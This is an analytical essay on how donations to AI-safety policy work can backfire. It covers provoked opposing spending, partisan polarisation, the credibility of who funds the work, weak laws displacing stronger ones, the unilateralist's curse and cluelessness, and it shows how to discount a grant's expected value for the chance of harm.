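An estimate of votes per dollar leaves out harms such as a policy researcher losing a government job over a $3,500 donation. Larger grants can do greater harm of this kind by provoking opponents into spending more, making AI a partisan issue, or helping to pass a law that leaves people less safe than before. If these harms are large enough, additional funding has no net benefit or does net harm.

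### When opponents respond

The simplest way to model opposing spending is to assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

chance of winning = own spending ÷ (own spending + opponents' spending)

Suppose supporters of an AI bill have $10 million and opponents have $40 million, so the supporters' chance of success is 20%. A donor then gives the supporters another $10 million. How much this raises their chance depends on how the opponents respond.

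| Opponents' response | Opponents' total | Supporters' chance | Price per percentage point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40m | 33% | $750,000 |
| Match the $10m | $50m | 29% | $1.2m |
| Double their spending too | $80m | 20% | No gain |
| Add $60m | $100m | 17% | A loss of three points |

Opponents who have four times as much money as supporters must spend $4 to cancel each extra dollar the supporters spend. If the supporters had four times as much, the opponents would need to spend only 25 cents. A donation therefore has more effect on the poorer side, unless it alarms rich opponents into a response like the one in the last row.

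Political spending can provoke opposing spending. Sledge reports that Public First launched a few months after the industry-funded Leading the Future, to counter it. The industry could likewise respond to a new campaign by its opponents. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, and it spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Even without the large gift that OpenAI's president cancelled, it may have tens of millions left to spend against a new campaign.

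Opponents can respond only to what they notice, which is an argument for quiet work. A television campaign is hard to miss, but few people outside a committee know who helped to draft a definition. Suppose opponents would match spending on a public campaign dollar for dollar but wouldn't notice a drafting project. In the example, drafting would then be the better use of money if a dollar spent on it were at least two-thirds as useful as a dollar spent on unopposed campaigning. But quiet work can't show legislators that voters care, and it can look sinister when a reporter finds it.

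The model also leaves a lot out. It gives a side with no opponents a 100% chance of winning, yet the phone companies had no organised opposition and still failed to get rid of the phone tax. It treats both sides' dollars as equally powerful, although most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which makes them much easier to stop than to pass. If each opposing dollar counts double, the supporters' initial chance of winning is 11% instead of 20%, and the extra $10 million raises it by nine percentage points instead of 13.

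The model's most doubtful assumption is that money decides the outcome. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the midterms. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of them, and the PACs spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. It was a very good year for Democrats, and a national swing can easily outweigh advertising. The model is useful for asking how opponents will respond, but a donor shouldn't treat its percentages as forecasts.

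### If AI becomes a partisan issue

Suppose a bill has 50 Democratic and 12 Republican votes in the Senate, two more than the 60 it needs. A campaign wins over two more Democrats but makes the bill look like a Democratic cause, and five Republicans withdraw their support. The bill now has 59 votes and fails, although the campaign can truthfully report that it gained support among the legislators it targeted.

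There are signs that AI could split the parties in this way. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes Democrats winning in November by running against the AI industry, and some of the winners promising to use their new majority against it. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and OpenAI's president and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans.

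Voters are less divided than the donors. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's October *AJC poll* (2026) of likely Georgia voters, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans had a small lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll on which party voters trust to handle AI. In an Associated Press-NORC poll the next month, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party.

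The gap between the parties widens when pollsters ask about slowing AI down. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that most people in both parties in the AP-NORC poll thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Donald Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. A campaign for safety inspections is therefore more likely to keep Republican support than a campaign for a slowdown.

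A donor can reduce the danger by paying for work that Republicans lead. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Republican representative from Utah who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Partisanship also matters less in a state where one party holds both the legislature and the governorship. A partisan campaign there may even speed up a law's passage, though the law will be easier to repeal when the other party takes over.

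### Who pays for the work

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the fellows drew attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and towards speculative disasters. They also suspected that the resulting rules would benefit the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested.

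The fellowship's defenders could fairly reply that scientific societies have paid for congressional fellows since the 1970s, and that Congress is short of people who understand AI. The coverage didn't show that any fellow had given bad advice, but the funding let opponents dismiss even good advice without answering it.

The same problem is worse in 2026 because AI companies and their founders now pay for some of the campaigning directly. Anthropic's ban on using its gift for elections may restrict Public First less than it seems to, because Public First can ask other donors to fund its election work while Anthropic funds the rest. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI that get most of their money from tech, despite their disagreement about regulation.

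This is an awkward position because two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good. After the election, Alex Bores said allying with "the worst parts of the AI industry" was "kryptonite for a campaign". He presumably didn't mean the Anthropic-linked network that had spent millions supporting him, but voters may not always make that distinction.

Money from a company with a stake in the rules can still do good. Anthropic's support makes it harder for opponents to claim that strict rules are unworkable, and a rule that would reduce risk is no worse because a company backs it. The source of the money matters more when a grantee needs people to believe it is independent. A campaign group can survive accusations of being partisan or well funded, but for an auditor of AI companies, $500,000 from twenty unconnected donors may be worth more than $1 million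 from one AI billionaire.

### Laws that make things worse

A weak rule can do harm by taking the place of a stronger one. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that the AI industry consistently sought a single national framework that would override state laws. Suppose that, without a national law, there is a 40% chance that states adopt audit rules that together remove one basis point of existential risk, an expected reduction of 0.4 of a basis point. A national transparency law would remove 0.2 of a basis point but prevent the states from acting, so passing it would increase expected risk by a net 0.2 of a basis point. A grant that raises the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points would therefore do an expected 0.02 of a basis point of harm, but the grantee, comparing the law with no rules at all, would report 0.02 of a basis point of good.

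Weak rules can also persuade people that the problem has been dealt with. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management is on course to produce procedures that suit large technology companies and their experts but don't reduce harm enough. The best reply is that early, weak rules may be the only ones available. Steven Callander, a political economist, models regulation as a race in which officials learn how to regulate a new industry while the industry gains the political power to shape the rules. If he is right, advocates who hold out for a perfect law may face a much stronger industry later. A donor can ask whether a weak bill lets states go further and lets officials tighten it later, because a bill that allows neither is much more likely to block stronger rules than to lead to them.

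*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) lists other ways AI rules can backfire. Wallsten, an economist who runs the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, wants donors to fund a new institute to study such questions. Compliance costs, for example, could keep small competitors out and protect the largest developers. That would clearly be bad for a donor worried about concentration of power. The effect on accidents is less clear, because a few large developers would bear more of the losses from their own mistakes, but each failure could affect more people.

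Rules can also push development elsewhere. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China. Wallsten cites estimates that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China after April 2025, at black-market premiums of 50%. Some buyers evade the controls, and the controls give China a reason to make its own chips, but the premium shows that they also raise costs. State safety laws are less likely to drive companies away if they apply to everyone who sells in the state, since a developer can't escape them by moving its office.

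The third harm is the delay of useful AI. Suppose a law reduces extinction risk by one basis point, saving 800,000 lives in expectation, but also delays by six months medical AI that would save 100,000 lives a year. The delay leads to 50,000 deaths, about 6% of the benefit. If the law reduces risk by only a twentieth of a basis point, saving 40,000 lives in expectation, it does more harm than good. Delay may also slow progress on safety, because developers learn from seeing how systems behave in use. The less a donor expects a rule to reduce risk, the more these harms matter, and donors who are confident of a large reduction can mostly ignore them.

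Wallsten says there is almost no rigorous evidence on whether particular AI rules change what developers do or how much risk results. This equally weakens the case for the rules and the claims that they cause harm. Nobody has measured how many developers a safety law drove abroad or how many useful products it delayed.

### When only one funder likes the idea

Some policy work can do harm even if only one group does it. An alarming advertisement might discredit more careful groups, or a badly chosen lawsuit might set a precedent that binds everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that well-meaning people will take such actions too often if each relies on their own judgement, because a mistake by the most optimistic person is enough for the action to go ahead.

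In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose a project's true value is −1, and each funder's error has a standard deviation of 1. A single funder then has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. The chance that at least one of n funders makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84ⁿ.

| Funders who decide independently | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
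|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the harmful project gets money | 16% | 29% | 50% | 97% |

Coefficient Giving sends proposals to more than 20 funders, which helps good projects that one funder has misjudged. But if the funders decided independently, a moderately harmful project would almost certainly find a backer too. In practice, they talk to one another and read the same arguments, which prevents some mistakes but can also lead all of them to make the same one. The optimizer's curse adds to the problem by making a funder's favourite project look better than it is.

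Bostrom and colleagues suggest that funders share what they know, hold a vote, or each demand a larger expected benefit before acting. If projects are as likely to be bad as good, and errors in estimating their value are typically about as large as the values themselves, each of two funders should act only when their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that a funder ask whether a project would still look good if every other funder had said no. In 1974 American biologists went further and agreed to stop certain genetic experiments until they had discussed the dangers together. The pause ended the following year, when they agreed on guidelines.

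One objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore the consensus. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons.

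The best compromise for a donor is to distinguish between projects that other funders consider useless and those they consider harmful. Paying for a report that four funders thought nobody would read risks only the donor's money. If the four thought a campaign would turn Republican senators against all AI legislation, funding it would also put other people's work at risk, and the donor should go ahead only if they can answer that specific worry.

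### Not knowing which way the effects run

People worried about AI risk helped to found both OpenAI and Anthropic. It is still unclear whether that made the world safer, because both companies do safety research but also compete to build more powerful models. A governance grant could have equally mixed effects. A law that slows American developers might give them time to fix dangerous flaws, or it might allow a less careful country to take the lead.

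In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about distant consequences. She calls one of them simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. For example, helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might not helping her. Nobody has any reason to think one is more likely than the other, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation.

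Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect each of two actions to have better long-run effects than the other, but no clear way to weigh those reasons. Malaria nets are an example. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The effect on population could be larger than the benefit to the children. The arguments for and against slowing AI seem similarly hard to weigh, so a donor can't assume that they cancel out.

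One response is to choose a probability for each possibility anyway and calculate the expected value, as every estimate so far has done. Greaves thinks this may be right, but she explores an alternative in which a person keeps a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't decide between. If a grant looks good under some of them and harmful under others, there may be no answer to whether the donor should make it. DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *Resource guide*, arguing that people who care impartially about everyone are clueless about the effects of their actions.

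A donor can prefer measures that help under many assumptions. The table compares two laws in three possible situations, with invented figures for how many basis points of risk each would remove. A minus sign means the law would add risk.

| | Fast progress, capable regulators | Slow progress | Close race with another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing | 5 | −1 | −3 |
| Reporting of accidents | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

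If the three situations are equally likely, licensing reduces risk by an average of 0.33 basis points and reporting reduces it by 0.27. If the race is twice as likely as either of the other situations, licensing increases risk by 0.5 basis points, while reporting still reduces it by 0.23. A donor who can't choose between these two sets of probabilities can expect reporting to help under both. But a donor who has good evidence for the first situation would give up nine-tenths of the benefit by choosing reporting over licensing.

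Another reply is to build up people and knowledge that will be useful whatever happens. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* (2026) doubts that it is impossible to justify even basic learning, or capacity building that has few other effects. It does seem strange to have no idea whether learning more would be good. But capacity can also serve bad ends. A fellowship might train someone who later helps an AI company weaken safety laws. Donors can check where former fellows have gone to work, which is much easier than predicting a law's effects fifty years from now.

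Donors can also favour reversible policies. A law might expire after five years unless the legislature renews it, or it might let an agency change the threshold that determines which models the law covers. But an expiry date gives opponents a regular chance to end the law, perhaps just as the danger is growing. It makes most sense for a rule whose effects are uncertain but will soon become visible, such as a new inspection system, and less sense for a treaty that works only if every country expects the others to comply.

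### Adding harm to the estimate

None of this requires a new kind of estimate. The donor adds a chance of harm to the one they already have:

value = benefit × (chance of helping − chance of harm × relative size of the harm)

The relative size is 1 if the harm would be as large as the benefit, and 2 if it would be twice as large.

The hypothetical $1 million grant for a law on inspecting developers' test environments removed 0.05 of a basis point, at $20 million per basis point. That estimate assumes the grant's premises are sound. If there is a 70% chance that they are and a 30% chance that the grant does as much harm instead, its expected value is 0.05 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.02 of a basis point. The harm could come from a careless inspector leaking a model, or from a clean inspection reassuring people about an unsafe company. The expected value is 60% lower than if success were certain, and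 the cost rises to $50 million per basis point.

A 30% chance of achieving nothing would have cut the grant's value by only 30%, to about $29 million per basis point. The same chance of doing harm as large as the benefit cuts the value by twice as much, because the harm also cancels some of the good in the other cases. If the harm were twice as large as the benefit, the grant would cost $200 million per basis point and fail the $100 million bar. If it were more than two and a third times as large, the donor should not make the grant at any price.

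Most policy grants change nothing, so the donor should compare the chance of harm with the chance of success. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of success, a 2% chance of doing equal harm and a 93% chance of making no difference. The 2% chance of harm reduces the campaign's expected value by 40%. Applicants are badly placed to estimate the chance of harm, so the donor should get an estimate from someone who thinks the project is a mistake. The donor should also avoid counting the same harm twice, for example by lowering a bill's chance of passing because of partisanship and then including partisanship in the estimate of harm.

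A funder can limit the damage by paying in instalments and writing down beforehand what would stop the next one. Any of these would be a good reason to stop:

- The bill has lost the provision that was supposed to reduce risk, or gained a clause that overrides stronger state laws, and the grantee still calls it a victory.
- Sponsors from one party are leaving, and they give the campaign as the reason.
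- Opponents are adding money faster than the supporters can, and they wouldn't have spent it otherwise.
- Officials or allied groups refuse to work with the grantee because of who funds it.
- The rule's main supporters are the companies it covers, while independent safety researchers oppose it.
- Several well-informed funders think the project harmful, and the grantee has no answer to their specific objection.
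- The grantee can't name any result that would persuade it to change course.
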